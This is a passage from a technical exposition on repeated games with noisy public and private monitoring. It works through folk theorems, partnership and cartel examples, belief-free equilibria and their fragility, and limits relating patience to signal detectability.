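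The version that Wolitzky proves in full builds on a one-shot equilibrium, as Friedman's theorem did for observed actions:

*Suppose the feasible and individually rational set has an interior, and every efficient combination of actions has pairwise full rank for every pair of players. Then, for every payoff combination v in the interior that gives each player more than some one-shot equilibrium does, there is a number δ\* below 1 such that v is a PPE payoff for every δ between δ\* and 1.*

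Pairwise full rank provides the transfers in every direction that gives weight to two or more players. It does not help in a direction such as (1, 0), where only player 1's payoff counts, because no other player's gain can offset a cut in player 1's bonus. Player 1 must therefore already be playing a best reply. The other players' payoffs carry no weight, so the promises to them can vary freely, and individual full rank is enough to keep them to the plan.

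The direction (−1, 0) determines the lowest payoff to which player 1 can be held. Player 1 can always be held to the one-shot equilibrium payoff, because that equilibrium needs no incentives. To hold player 1 to the minmax payoff, the others have to punish with actions that they may dislike, and signals must reveal whether they take them. The second version of the theorem therefore requires that, for each player, some combination of actions that holds the player to the minmax has individual full rank for everyone else. Every payoff combination in the interior of the individually rational set is then a PPE payoff for patient enough players. In the partnership, the two versions give the same payoffs, since mutual shirking is both the one-shot equilibrium and the minmax. For firms that compete by choosing quantities, only the second version gives payoffs below the one-shot profit.

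These conditions are stronger than the theorem needs. According to the blog post *fudenberg levine and maskin* (2010), a single combination of actions with pairwise full rank, possibly randomised, is enough for the first version. Typical games have one if there are at least as many public signals as any two players have actions in total. The post also quotes the 1994 paper, which attributes the inefficiency in Radner, Myerson and Maskin's partnership game to the small number of public outcomes. The partners in that game choose among infinitely many effort levels but see only success or failure.

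One combination is enough because the rank of the table depends on the probabilities with which players randomise, and if it reaches its maximum for some probabilities, it does so for almost all of them. For example, suppose two firms in a cartel like Green and Porter's can each produce a low or a high output and see only a price that depends on their total output and on demand. If both are supposed to produce the low output, overproduction by either firm has the same effect on the price, so pairwise full rank fails no matter how many prices there are. But if one firm is supposed to produce the low output and the other the high one, the first can only raise the total, which makes low prices more likely, and the second can only lower it, which makes high prices more likely. With at least three price levels, this combination will typically have pairwise full rank.

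The firms can therefore both produce the low output almost all the time, as long as each occasionally produces more and one does so slightly more often than the other. The price is then very slightly better evidence against one firm than the other, and the firms can respond by shifting future market share between them. In principle, two extremely patient firms could collude almost perfectly this way, losing little profit to price wars. So the price wars in Green and Porter's model depend on the firms acting alike as well as on the noise.

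Real firms seem unlikely to do this. The evidence would be so weak that the transfers would have to be enormous, and the theorem allows for this only by letting δ approach 1 while the signals stay fixed. In the limit, it matters only whether the signals can distinguish two deviations, not how well. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (2023) instead lets patience and signal precision vary together.

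### When two signals are all there is

When pairwise full rank fails, the score method still gives the answer. In the original partnership, with one result a month and *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1, the scores for the total payoff are:

| Actions | Total payoff today | Unavoidable loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **One works alone** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Both shirk** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

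The best score is 2, which confirms the earlier limit for partners who don't randomise. They can reach it in two ways. If both work, they produce 4 and destroy half of it. If only one works, they produce 2 and destroy nothing, because only one partner needs to be deterred. In that case, a good month comes 80 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of the time if the partner who should be working secretly shirks. A transfer worth 1/0.7, or about 1.43, is then enough to deter shirking. The other partner is supposed to shirk and has no reason to work.

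The partners can use this every month. Whoever has the lower promised payoff works alone, and that partner's promise rises by more after a good month than after a bad one. The other's promise falls by the same amount, so the two always total 2. The set of all divisions of 2 that give each partner between 1/7 and 13/7 is self-generating for any δ of at least 8/11, or about 0.73. The partners can therefore get 1 each by taking turns, without risking a breakdown and at a δ well below the 0.91 that they need for the tolerant grim trigger.

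In some games taking turns is also the best that players can do. van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2015), in *Efficient outcomes in repeated games with limited monitoring*, study players who get in each other's way, such as users of a resource that only one can use efficiently at a time. They prove that two signals can then be enough for exactly efficient payoffs, even if the players are not arbitrarily patient. One of their examples is a partnership in which two people interfere with each other when both exert effort. The partnership in this report would become such a game if working together gave each partner only 0.9 instead of 2. Taking turns would then be efficient, and the equilibrium just described would achieve efficiency at a δ of 0.73.

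Green and Porter asked why firms don't simply overlook a low price that they know nobody caused. Such equilibria also avoid this problem. When every continuation payoff is efficient, the players can never all prefer to abandon the plan for another one, because any change that helps one of them hurts somebody else.

In the original partnership, where working together is worth 4, occasional secret shirking lifts the partners slightly above the limit of 2, and the score method gives the exact gain. Suppose each shirks with probability *s* and otherwise works. A partner who works gets 2 if the other works and −1 otherwise, which is 2 − 3*s* on average. The chance of a bad month is then 0.1 + 0.1*s*, and a shirk raises it by 0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.7*s*, or 0.1 + 0.6*s*. The expected loss from punishments is the first number divided by the second, as in the tolerant grim trigger, so each partner's payoff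 is

2 − 3*s* − (1 + *s*)/(1 + 6*s*).

This is 1 with no shirking and reaches its maximum of (7 − √15)/3, about 1.04, when *s* is a little under 5 per cent. The gain comes from the 0.7*s* term, because a shirk is much easier to detect when the other partner is also shirking. The expected loss from punishments falls from 1 to 0.81, while the shirking itself loses about 0.15.

This extra 0.04 is fragile, because the punishment that keeps the partners willing to randomise must match the exact value of δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* studies PPE whose strategies remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ. It shows that without a public coin, for almost all payoffs and signal probabilities, such strategies can involve randomising only where the players follow a one-shot equilibrium. Under this restriction, the partners' total would again be at most 2. A folk theorem still holds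 under this stricter test if every combination of actions without randomising has pairwise full rank and the signals meet one further mild condition. Partners who can tell whose fault a bad month probably was therefore do not need to know exactly how patient they are. The theorem covers the interior of the feasible payoffs above a floor, which for each player is the lower of the worst one-shot equilibrium payoff and the minmax payoff when nobody randomises. This floor can be higher than the minmax payoff.

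## When each player sees a different signal

Every result so far under noisy monitoring has relied on a signal that all players see. Suppose instead that each partner gets a private report on the other's work, much as Stigler's sellers watch their own customers. Partner 1 may get a bad report in a month when partner 2 gets a good one, and neither knows what the other saw. If partner 1 then starts to shirk, partner 2 finds out only through later reports, which are also noisy. One partner may therefore be punishing the other, who still thinks both are cooperating.

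Without a shared record, the self-generation method also stops working, because no large class of equilibria has the recursive structure that the method relies on (Wolitzky 2024, *Topics in Repeated Games*).

### A punishment that nobody would carry out

Wolitzky shows the difficulty in a game of only two rounds. The first round is the partnership. The second stands in for the rest of the relationship:

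| | Player 2 plays G | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays G** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the second round, it is an equilibrium for both partners to play G and also for both to play B. If they see each other's actions, they can cooperate even though they know when the game ends, as in the twelve-month partnership. They both work and then play G, but they threaten to play B if anyone shirks.

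Now suppose each partner sees only a private report on the other's work, which is right 99 per cent of the time, and errors in the two reports are independent. The partners plan to work and then to play G after a good report and B after a bad one. Suppose partner 1 works and gets a bad report. Under the plan partner 2 certainly worked, so the report must be wrong. Partner 1 also worked, so partner 2 has probably seen a good report and will play G. Partner 1 expects 2.97 from playing G and 0.01 from playing B, and so ignores the bad report. Partner 2 can foresee this, and so shirks.

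The same reasoning rules out cooperation in the first round of any *strict equilibrium*, one in which every departure from the plan makes a player worse off:

1. Players don't randomise in a strict equilibrium, so each partner knows what the other does in the first round.
2. Because errors are independent, a partner's own report gives no information about what the other saw. The chance that the other will play G is the same after a good report as after a bad one.
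3. The partner therefore faces the same choice after either report and, having only one best action, makes the same choice.
4. What happens in the second round then doesn't depend on the reports, so shirking in the first round has no consequences, and both partners shirk.

This argument holds however accurate the reports are, as long as they can be wrong. The plan works if reports are perfect, because a bad report can only mean that the partner shirked. It fails if reports are wrong once in a million times. An error is then very unlikely, but a partner who follows the plan shirks with probability zero, so a bad report must be an error.

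*On the theory of repeated games with private information. I* (Matsushima, 1991) extends the result to infinitely repeated games. The theorem concerns equilibria that satisfy *independence of irrelevant information*, meaning that a player acts the same way after any two private histories that lead to the same beliefs about what the others have seen. Suppose the stage game has only one equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, and the signals are independent, with every signal possible after every action. Then the only equilibrium that satisfies the condition and involves no randomising is to repeat the stage-game equilibrium forever. The proof applies the two-round argument round by round. In the partnership, this means the partners always shirk, however patient they are.

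### Keeping each other guessing

A bad report would be evidence of shirking if partner 1 thought that partner 2 might really have shirked. So suppose each partner secretly shirks now and then, and plays B afterwards. A partner who worked and got a bad report is willing to play B if the other is at least 75 per cent likely to play B. When 1 per cent of reports are wrong, this requires each partner to shirk about 3 per cent of the time, so that roughly three out of four bad reports are about real shirking.

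The partners must also be indifferent between working and shirking, or they would not randomise. If the threat of B always applied, each would be indifferent only if they expected the other to shirk 48 per cent of the time. They can do better by weakening the threat with a weighted coin that they both see after the first round. With probability 0.53 the reports affect what they play next, and otherwise both play G regardless. Each partner then needs to shirk only 3 per cent of the time and gets about 4.85 over the two rounds. Each would get 5 if they could trust each other, and 3 in the best strict equilibrium, where both shirk and then play G.

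Sekiguchi used the same idea in 1997 to prove the first positive result for infinitely repeated games with private signals. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, explains the construction step by step. At the start, each partner privately chooses between two plans. One is to shirk forever. The other is grim trigger, which here means working until the first bad report and then shirking forever. When reports are almost perfect, the probability of the first plan that leaves the other partner indifferent is close to

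*s* = (3δ − 1)/(2δ).

If δ is 0.34, just above the grim-trigger threshold of 1/3, this is only 3 per cent and the average payoff is about 1.92.

A partner's best choice now depends only on the probability that the other is already shirking for good. If this is clearly below *s*, working is best, and if it is clearly above *s*, shirking is best. The reports must therefore move this belief to the right side of *s*. A good report pushes it close to zero. If errors are much rarer than *s*, a bad report at the end of the first month most likely means that the other chose to shirk from the start. After a long run of good reports, that explanation is no longer plausible. It is then about equally likely that this month's report is wrong or that the other got a wrong report last month and has begun to shirk. The belief jumps to about one half, still far above 3 per cent, so the partner prefers to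 shirk, as the plan requires.

The construction works only when δ is close to 1/3, but more patient partners can still use it by splitting their relationship into several. At a δ of 0.9, they can treat months 1, 11, 21 and so on as one relationship and months 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, for a total of ten relationships. The next round of each relationship is ten months away, so it has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

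Sekiguchi notes that this falls short of a folk theorem. It approximates only the cooperative payoff, and it requires increasingly accurate signals as well as patient players. V. Bhaskar and Ichiro Obara later extended the approach to other versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the general name for games like the partnership, including some with more than two players. Economists call these equilibria *belief-based*. Sugaya (2012) writes in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that the beliefs become too complicated to track when signals are neither nearly perfect nor nearly public.

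### Signals that are nearly public

The impossibility result also assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that a clerk writes down one result a month, which each partner occasionally misreads. A partner who reads "bad" can be fairly sure that the other did too, so punishing is a best reply and neither partner needs to randomise.

This is not enough for every strategy to remain an equilibrium. Grim trigger can fail with the earlier probabilities of a good month: 0.9 if both partners work, 0.8 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Suppose that misreadings are a hundred times rarer than bad months. A partner reads "bad", starts to shirk, and then reads four good results in a row. Each good month is eight times as likely if the other partner is still working than if both are shirking, so four of them raise the odds of a misreading from 1:100 to about 41:1. The partner would now rather work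 again, but grim trigger requires shirking forever.

Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, prove that a strict equilibrium based on public signals survives if the private noise is small enough and players react only to a fixed number of recent signals. A misreading then stops mattering after that many rounds. The strategy of working after each good month and shirking after each bad one meets this requirement, since it depends only on the last signal. Strategies in which an early signal can matter forever generally fail when private signals are varied enough, even if those signals are almost public. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, show that under a full-rank condition, strategies with bounded memory can achieve every perfect public equilibrium payoff above a floor.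 This is enough for a version of the folk theorem with nearly public signals.

### Telling each other what they saw

Players can also create a public record by talking. In 1998, Olivier Compte proved a folk theorem for players who publicly announce their private signals, and Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima proved another. The announcements replace public signals, so the earlier methods apply again as long as the players tell the truth.

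If a bad announcement by partner 1 about partner 2 led to a payment from 2 to 1, partner 1 would make a bad announcement every month. A third partner solves this problem by reporting on the other two, who pay each other according to the report. Partner 3 gains nothing from lying, but nothing from telling the truth either. The conditions that Kandori and Matsushima used have this form. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2023) describes them as requiring that, for any two players, the signals of everyone else be enough to detect the pair's deviations and tell them apart.

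### Making beliefs irrelevant

Michele Piccione avoided the problem of tracking beliefs by designing strategies for which beliefs don't matter, as did Ely and Välimäki (1999) in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In a *belief-free equilibrium*, each player's plan would still be a best reply if the player secretly learned everything the other had seen.

Wolitzky builds one for the prisoner's dilemma, and it works as follows in the partnership. Each report is wrong with probability ε, independently of the other. Each partner is privately in one of two states:

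- In the Good state, the partner works. After a good report the partner stays in Good. After a bad one, the partner moves to Bad with probability *b*.
- In the Bad state, the partner shirks. After a bad report the partner stays in Bad. After a good one, the partner moves to Good with probability *g*.

Let V<sub>G</sub> and V<sub>B</sub> be partner 1's average payoff when partner 2 is in Good or in Bad. If partner 2 is in Good, partner 1 gets

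- from working: 2(1 − δ) + δ[V<sub>G</sub> − ε*b*(V<sub>G</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)]
- from shirking: 3(1 − δ) + δ[V<sub>G</sub> − (1 − ε)*b*(V<sub>G</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)]

If partner 2 is in Bad, partner 1 gets

- from working: −(1 − δ) + δ[V<sub>B</sub> + (1 − ε)*g*(V<sub>G</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)]
- from shirking: δ[V<sub>B</sub> + ε*g*(V<sub>G</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)]

Choosing *b* and *g* so that working and shirking pay the same in both cases gives

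V<sub>G</sub> = 2 − ε/(1 − 2ε), V<sub>B</sub> = ε/(1 − 2ε), *b* = *g* = (1 − δ)/(2δ(1 − 3ε)).

The solution is valid if ε is below 1/3 and δ is at least 1/(3 − 6ε), which keeps the switching probabilities at or below 1. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.9, the payoffs are 1.99 and 0.01, and both switching probabilities are 5.7 per cent. A partner in Good therefore ignores 94 per cent of bad reports. While the other keeps working, a partner leaves Good by mistake about once every 1,750 months and returns after about 18 months.

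Partner 1's payoff depends only on partner 2's state, and partner 1 can't do anything to improve it. So partner 1 has no reason to guess that state and is willing to follow the plan. By choosing a starting state at random, partner 2 can give partner 1 any average payoff between 0.01 and 1.99, and partner 1 can do the same for partner 2. Ely and Välimäki proved that every feasible and individually rational payoff of the prisoner's dilemma can be achieved if players are patient and signals are accurate enough.

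The impossibility result does not apply to this equilibrium because it violates independence of irrelevant information. If both partners start in Good, a partner who gets a bad report in the first month knows it is false. That partner still moves to Bad 5.7 per cent of the time, because shirking does not lower their expected payoff.

The loss ε/(1 − 2ε) has the same formula as in the tolerant grim trigger, and more patience doesn't reduce it here either. With inaccurate signals the construction can fail completely. If a report is good with probability 0.9 when the other player works and 0.8 when the other shirks, the same equations give a payoff of 1 in the Good state and 8 in the Bad state, which is impossible. In *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Matsushima (2004) removed the need for accuracy in the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals by using review strategies, in which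 players judge one another on many rounds of signals at once.

### How far the theorem now reaches

*The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) proves the folk theorem for nearly perfect signals in every finite game that meets the usual full-dimension condition, with any number of players. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) shows that signals need not be nearly perfect when there are two players, and that the theorem holds for almost all such games if each player has enough different signals. Neither result requires the players to talk or to have a public coin.

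Sugaya's earlier work explains the strategy behind such proofs. He first lets the players talk and later replaces the messages with actions. He divides play into long blocks, and at the end of each block a player announces what they will do in the next one. If the announcement is wrong given what the other player has seen, that player adjusts so that keeping to it becomes optimal, but also punishes the mistake. Players therefore try to announce correctly, and don't have to keep revising their plans as they learn more during a block.

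If the players can talk, Sugaya needs only that, for each player, somebody else's signals can statistically distinguish that player's actions. The original two-signal partnership meets this condition, so patient partners who can talk can come as close as they like to 2 each, even though both see only one public result. The earlier ceiling of 1 each for partners who don't randomise applies when they use only the public signals. Sugaya also attributes the inefficiency in the partnership of Radner and colleagues to this restriction.

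In large groups, players may see some people's actions perfectly and others' not at all. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players on a network who observe only their neighbors and talk only to them. The folk theorem holds for every payoff function that meets the usual interior condition if and only if the network stays connected after any one player is removed. A chain fails this test. In a chain of three, for example, the players at the ends learn about each other only through the middle one, who could hide a deviation or invent one. A ring passes because news can also travel the other way round.

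In Benso's model, players pass on a deviator's name and the date of the deviation, and attach a fresh random number to each message to help expose forgeries. Once everyone knows the name, they punish the deviator and then reward the punishers, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof. In a ring of ten players, the communication phase lasts 119 rounds, so the theorem relies on players being patient enough to wait.

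### The trouble with exact indifference

In most of these constructions, players must act differently after different signals even though they have no reason to prefer one action to another. In the belief-free partnership, working and shirking give a partner exactly the same payoff in every month, and the plan alone determines which one the partner chooses. Game theorists have long accepted randomising between equally good actions, partly because of a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1973. If each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only that player observes, players with strict preferences will usually look to everyone else as if they were randomising with the original probabilities. Economists say that the variation *purifies* the equilibrium.

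Barton (2026) proves in *(Ab)using Indifference* that this defence fails for belief-free equilibria. Suppose a partner's cost of working varies between 0.99 and 1.01 from month to month, and only that partner knows it. Under the plan above, a partner whose cost is above 1 does better by shirking, and one whose cost is below 1 does better by working, whichever state they are in. The reports then no longer affect what anyone does, so a shirk has no later consequences and both partners shirk every month. Adjusting *b* and *g* doesn't help, because it only changes the cost at which a partner is indifferent, and the chance of having exactly that cost is zero.

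Barton's general principle is that players with such private tastes ignore private information that is irrelevant to their own payoffs and to what they expect others to do. A belief-free equilibrium can therefore only repeat one-shot equilibria. Some strategies close to the original ones might survive, but players following them would again have to care about one another's beliefs. Wolitzky raises a similar worry and calls the question subtle and not fully understood.

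Heller (2017) reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether a population would keep playing such an equilibrium. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* shows that in the prisoner's dilemma, a small group of newcomers who always shirk can take over. In the partnership with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.9, such a newcomer gets 1.99 against a follower of the plan who starts in Good, exactly what another follower would get. Against another newcomer, a newcomer gets 0, while a follower would get −0.66 because it repeatedly works alone. Newcomers therefore do better than followers in any mixed population. Heller also proves that in any game, a belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable only if it just repeats one-shot equilibria, and that the belief-based equilibria of Bhaskar and Obara are unstable too.

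The indifference also depends on the exact discount factor. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the switching probability needed for indifference falls from 5.7 to 2.7 per cent. Partners who kept using 5.7 per cent would strictly prefer to work even in the Bad state, so neither would punish. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* proves that, with independent private signals, constant shirking is the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that can remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ.

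This last problem does not arise in every game. The same paper includes a game in which two "doves" get 4 each, a hawk gets 5 against a dove's 1, and two hawks get 0. Reports are right 90 per cent of the time. In odd rounds both players choose dove. In even rounds, a player whose last report was hawk chooses hawk, and one whose last report was dove chooses hawk 4/9 of the time. Each player therefore faces hawk exactly half the time in even rounds, as in the one-shot equilibrium, so both actions are equally good in that round at any δ. A player who had chosen hawk in the odd round would instead face hawk 17 times out of 18, which is enough to deter anyone with a δ of 0.8 or more. Patient players average about 3.25, compared with 2.5 in the symmetric one-shot equilibrium. But players still react to signals they know to be irrelevant, so Barton's objection stands.

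### Giving players a reason to react

Barton names two changes that could restore such equilibria. One is to let the private signals be slightly correlated. A partner who gets a bad report then learns something about what the other partner saw, and therefore about what the other will do next, so they have a reason to react. Strict equilibria are possible again, and these also avoid Heller's objection. Heller cites work by Kandori in which sufficiently correlated signals support a strict equilibrium with substantial cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

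The other change is to let the signal affect a player's own payoff. A partner who resents a bad report may like working slightly less after one, and shirk for that reason. In either case, the new motive has to be stronger than the ordinary variation in tastes, or that variation will still decide what players do. Barton also warns that which equilibria survive depends on the change made. In some related games where players exchange messages, adding a little sympathy between them leaves only equilibria in which the messages carry no information.

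Letting players communicate helps with part of the problem. In the equilibria of Compte and of Kandori and Matsushima, players strictly prefer their prescribed actions and are indifferent only about what to report. Heller finds that this is enough for a weaker form of stability, in which newcomers cannot do better than the incumbents but may do equally well. McLean and colleagues prove a folk theorem under a stricter requirement, that a player lose at least some fixed amount from any deviation that matters, whether in action or in message. Their theorem also requires conditions on how well the combined messages reveal deviations.

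The stricter requirement rules out some punishments. Players can't randomise, so the lowest payoff the others can impose on a player may be higher than the usual minmax. A player being punished must also strictly prefer to go along with the punishment. In the partnership, the requirement doesn't weaken punishment, because a partner who works while the other shirks loses 1.

Strict incentives for honest reports also require correlated signals. With independent signals, a player's own signal doesn't change what they expect others to report, so the message that is best after a good signal is also best after a bad one, by the same reasoning as in the two-round example. Heller left open in 2017 whether any equilibrium could make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals and no communication. If none can, firms whose private signals are nearly independent may have to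 communicate to collude.

Barton thinks research should turn to belief-based equilibria in which players' tastes vary privately, and predicts that these will look different from belief-free ones. In the belief-free partnership, players must punish bad reports more often when reports are noisier. At a δ of 0.9, the probability of punishing a bad report rises from 5.7 to 7.9 per cent when the error rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent. When players must be convinced that somebody really shirked, noisier reports require more real shirking, as in the two-round example. Barton argues informally that punishments must then become more lenient, so that enough players are tempted to shirk for a bad report to be believable.

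## How much patience and how much information cooperation needs

Because the folk theorems for noisy signals fix the signals first and then let δ approach 1, enough patience can make up for signals that barely respond to a deviation.

A theorem that holds the signals fixed does not cover relationships in which the signals change, and information often changes along with patience. Partners who switch from monthly to daily decisions have a δ much closer to 1, because tomorrow counts almost as much as today, but they learn far less from a day's result than from a month's. When a cartel grows from three firms to three hundred, its members may be as patient as before, but the market price hardly responds to any one of them.

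### A limit on every equilibrium

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in any Nash equilibrium, for any player and any way of deviating,

deviation gain ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

All three quantities are averages over all rounds, with later rounds discounted. The *deviation gain* is how much the player would add to the current round's payoff by following a rule such as "shirk whenever the plan says work".

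*Detectability* measures how far the deviation shifts the distribution of signals. It is the chi-squared divergence, the sum over all signals of the squared change in a signal's probability divided by its probability when the player complies. If shirking cuts the chance of a good month from 0.9 to 0.8, detectability is 0.01/0.9 + 0.01/0.1, or about 0.11. If the partners can also tell poor months from disastrous ones, with the probabilities used earlier, it rises to 0.29, because shirking makes a disaster six times as likely.

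*Payoff variance* is the variance of the player's one-round payoffs as play moves among different outcomes. If both partners worked every month, it would be zero, and so would the limit on the gain from shirking. The gain is 1, so they can't work every month, as Levin showed.

The proof starts from a single round, in which a player who deviates loses expected continuation payoff because bad signals become more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this loss is at most the square root of the product of detectability and the variance of the continuation payoff. Continuation payoffs must therefore vary widely to deter deviations that are hard to detect. Sugaya and Wolitzky add up these variances across rounds. Each round's signal adds new variance to the player's expected payoff, and this variance must come from payoffs that vary in later rounds, fairly soon because of discounting. The discounted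 total of the required variances therefore can't exceed δ/(1 − δ) times a corresponding total of payoff variances. A convexity argument then turns this sum over rounds into the statement about averages.

The limit holds whether signals are public or private. It would hold even if the players saw no signals themselves and a mediator, who saw them all, privately told each player what to do. Such a mediator can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of the original game, so keeping signals private or withholding feedback cannot overcome the limit.

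The ratio of detectability to 1 − δ therefore decides how much cooperation is possible. Players care mainly about the next 1/(1 − δ) rounds or so, and the ratio measures roughly how much evidence builds up in that time. When δ is 0.99, the ratio is about 11 if detectability is 0.11, but only about 0.11 if a shirk cuts the chance of a good month from 0.9 to 0.89. If the ratio is small enough, average play in every equilibrium is close to a *correlated equilibrium* of the one-round game, which is a pattern of play, possibly coordinated by private recommendations, in which nobody gains by ignoring their own recommendation.

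Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse for public signals that measure each player's action separately and independently. If detectability is many times larger than 1 − δ for every act of disobedience, then nearly every payoff combination that improves on the one-shot equilibria is a PPE payoff. The required multiple depends on the game and on how close the payoffs are to the edge of the payoff set, but not on which of these signals the players observe. The result also requires the probability of every signal to be many times larger than 1 − δ. If the only strong evidence of disobedience came from a signal seen once in a million rounds, the reaction needed to deter it might be larger than the set of equilibrium payoffs allows.

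### Where the square root comes from

A player who deviates gains in one round, which has weight 1 − δ, and puts at risk the future, which has weight δ. If the players let their whole future depend on the result of one round, incentives in that round can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). Incentives can't grow this fast in every round, because the future can't depend entirely on every round's result.

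Wolitzky explains the square root with a *review strategy*, in which players collect signals over a block of rounds before they reward or punish anyone. Radner used such reviews in his 1985 work on owners and managers. A review can last only about 1/(1 − δ) rounds, because the outcome of a much longer one comes too late to matter.

Suppose a partner passes the review if enough months were good, and a month is good 90 per cent of the time. With a δ of 0.99, the review covers 100 months, the number of good months has a standard deviation of 3, and the chance that a given month decides the outcome is at most about 13 per cent. With a δ of 0.9999, the review covers 10,000 months, the standard deviation is 30, and that chance is at most about 1.3 per cent. Raising 1/(1 − δ) a hundredfold therefore makes the gain from one shirk a hundred times less important but each month ten times less likely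 to matter, so incentives become only ten times stronger.

### What a given accuracy allows

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply their limit to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −1. Everyone sees a separate signal of each player's action, which is right with probability π. The detectability of defecting when one should cooperate is

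D = (2π − 1)²/(π(1 − π)),

which is 7.1 when π is 0.9 and only 0.04 when π is 0.55.

Take the rule "always defect". It gains 1 in each round in which the player should have cooperated, and its detectability is D in those same rounds. Squaring the limit and cancelling shows that the share of such rounds is at most K times the payoff variance, where K = δD/(1 − δ). This share is at least *c*, the share of rounds in which both cooperate. For at least one player, the variance is at most 2.5(1 − *c*). So *c* ≤ 2.5K(1 − *c*), which gives

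*c* ≤ 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* = (2/5) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × π(1 − π)/(2π − 1)².

If signals are right 55 per cent of the time and δ is 0.99, *x* is 0.1 and the players can both cooperate in at most 91 per cent of rounds. If δ is 0.9, *x* is 1.1 and the limit is 48 per cent. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the limit as 1 − *x*, which is almost the same when *x* is small. With δ at 0.9, their formula would rule out mutual cooperation, but their inequality does not imply that.

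A slightly lower δ rules out cooperation. Let *c* be the share of rounds in which both players cooperate and *m* the share in which exactly one does. The variance of a player's payoff is at most the average squared payoff, and the two players' squared payoffs add up to 2 when both cooperate and to 5 when one does. Adding the two players' inequalities therefore gives 2*c* + *m* ≤ K(2*c* + 5*m*). If K is below 1/5, *c* and *m* must both be zero. At 55 per cent accuracy, K is below 1/5 when δ is below about 0.83, so nobody cooperates in any equilibrium.

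These are upper limits, and players may be unable to reach them. For players to average 0.9 each, the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ must be at least about 2. Sugaya and Wolitzky construct an equilibrium with this payoff, for players who move very frequently, when the ratio is at least 339. The gap is partly due to the limit being loose near the efficient payoff. In companion work, they show that the distance between the equilibrium payoffs and the edge of the feasible set shrinks no faster than roughly the square root of (1 − δ)/detectability. A hundredfold increase in the ratio cuts that distance to about a tenth at best.

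### Moving more often

When players observe each other's actions, a lower interest rate and more frequent decisions have the same effect, because both raise δ. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies these changes separately when signals are noisy, along with a third change, a shorter delay before accumulated information reaches the partners.

Wolitzky illustrates their main idea with the partnership. The partners decide every Δ months and discount at a rate *r* a month, so δ = e^(−*r*Δ). In the *bad news* version, breakdowns happen at random, at a rate β when both work and at a higher rate μ when anyone shirks. A round is good if it passes without a breakdown, so *p* = e^(−βΔ) and *q* = e^(−μΔ). For partners who always act alike, the best payoff is still 2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*). In short rounds, 1 − *p* is about βΔ and *p* − *q* about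 (μ − β)Δ. Δ cancels, and the payoff approaches

2 − β/(μ − β).

The partners can reach it if *r* is below 2μ − 3β.

In the *good news* version, the random events are successes, and effort makes them more frequent. A round is good if a success occurs. When rounds are short, *p* and *q* are both close to 0, so the condition for cooperation, δ(3*p* − 2*q*) ≥ 1, fails at any interest rate.

Suppose *r* is 1 per cent a month. Breakdowns occur at a rate of 0.1 a month if both work and 0.3 otherwise, while successes occur at a rate of 0.3 if both work and 0.1 otherwise. The best payoffs for partners who always act alike are:

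| Time between decisions | Bad news | Good news |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0 | 1.90 |
| 6 months | 0.82 | 1.57 |
| 3 months | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 1 month | 1.42 | 0 |
| 1 day | 1.50 | 0 |

On most days nothing happens, whether or not the partners work. If the occasional event is a breakdown, which is three times as likely when someone shirks, the partners can overlook quiet days and sometimes punish after a breakdown. If the event is a success, they can't reward it with anything better than the cooperation they already have. They would have to punish after quiet days instead, and nearly every day is quiet even when both partners work.

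The partners fail because they can only punish both of them at once. If each partner's successes were separately visible, a success could shift future payoff to that partner from the other, and Sugaya and Wolitzky's folk theorem would apply at a low enough interest rate. The general limit does not explain the failure, because detectability and 1 − δ both shrink in proportion to Δ, so their ratio approaches a constant.

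Signals with normally distributed noise, such as a price averaged over a short period, produce the same kind of failure. Suppose the partners see a number that averages 1 if both work and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 1/Δ. Their best plan is to punish when the number falls below some cutoff. Shirking gains a partner 1, so it must raise the expected punishment by at least 1. But honest partners must expect to lose less than 2 a round to false alarms, since 2 is all they earn. Shirking must therefore raise the chance of punishment by more than half the chance of a false alarm.

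In short rounds, a shirk barely shifts the distribution, so only an extreme cutoff passes this test. Results that extreme are so rare that the punishment must be enormous to deter shirking. When Δ is 0.1, the cutoff must be about 0.85 standard deviations below the average, and the punishment must be at least 10 times the one-round gain from shirking. At an interest rate of 1 per cent, the partners can threaten a punishment of up to about 2,000 times that gain. When Δ is 0.01, the cutoff must be about 3.9 standard deviations below the average, and the punishment must be at least 37,000 times the gain, but the partners can threaten only about 20,000 times.

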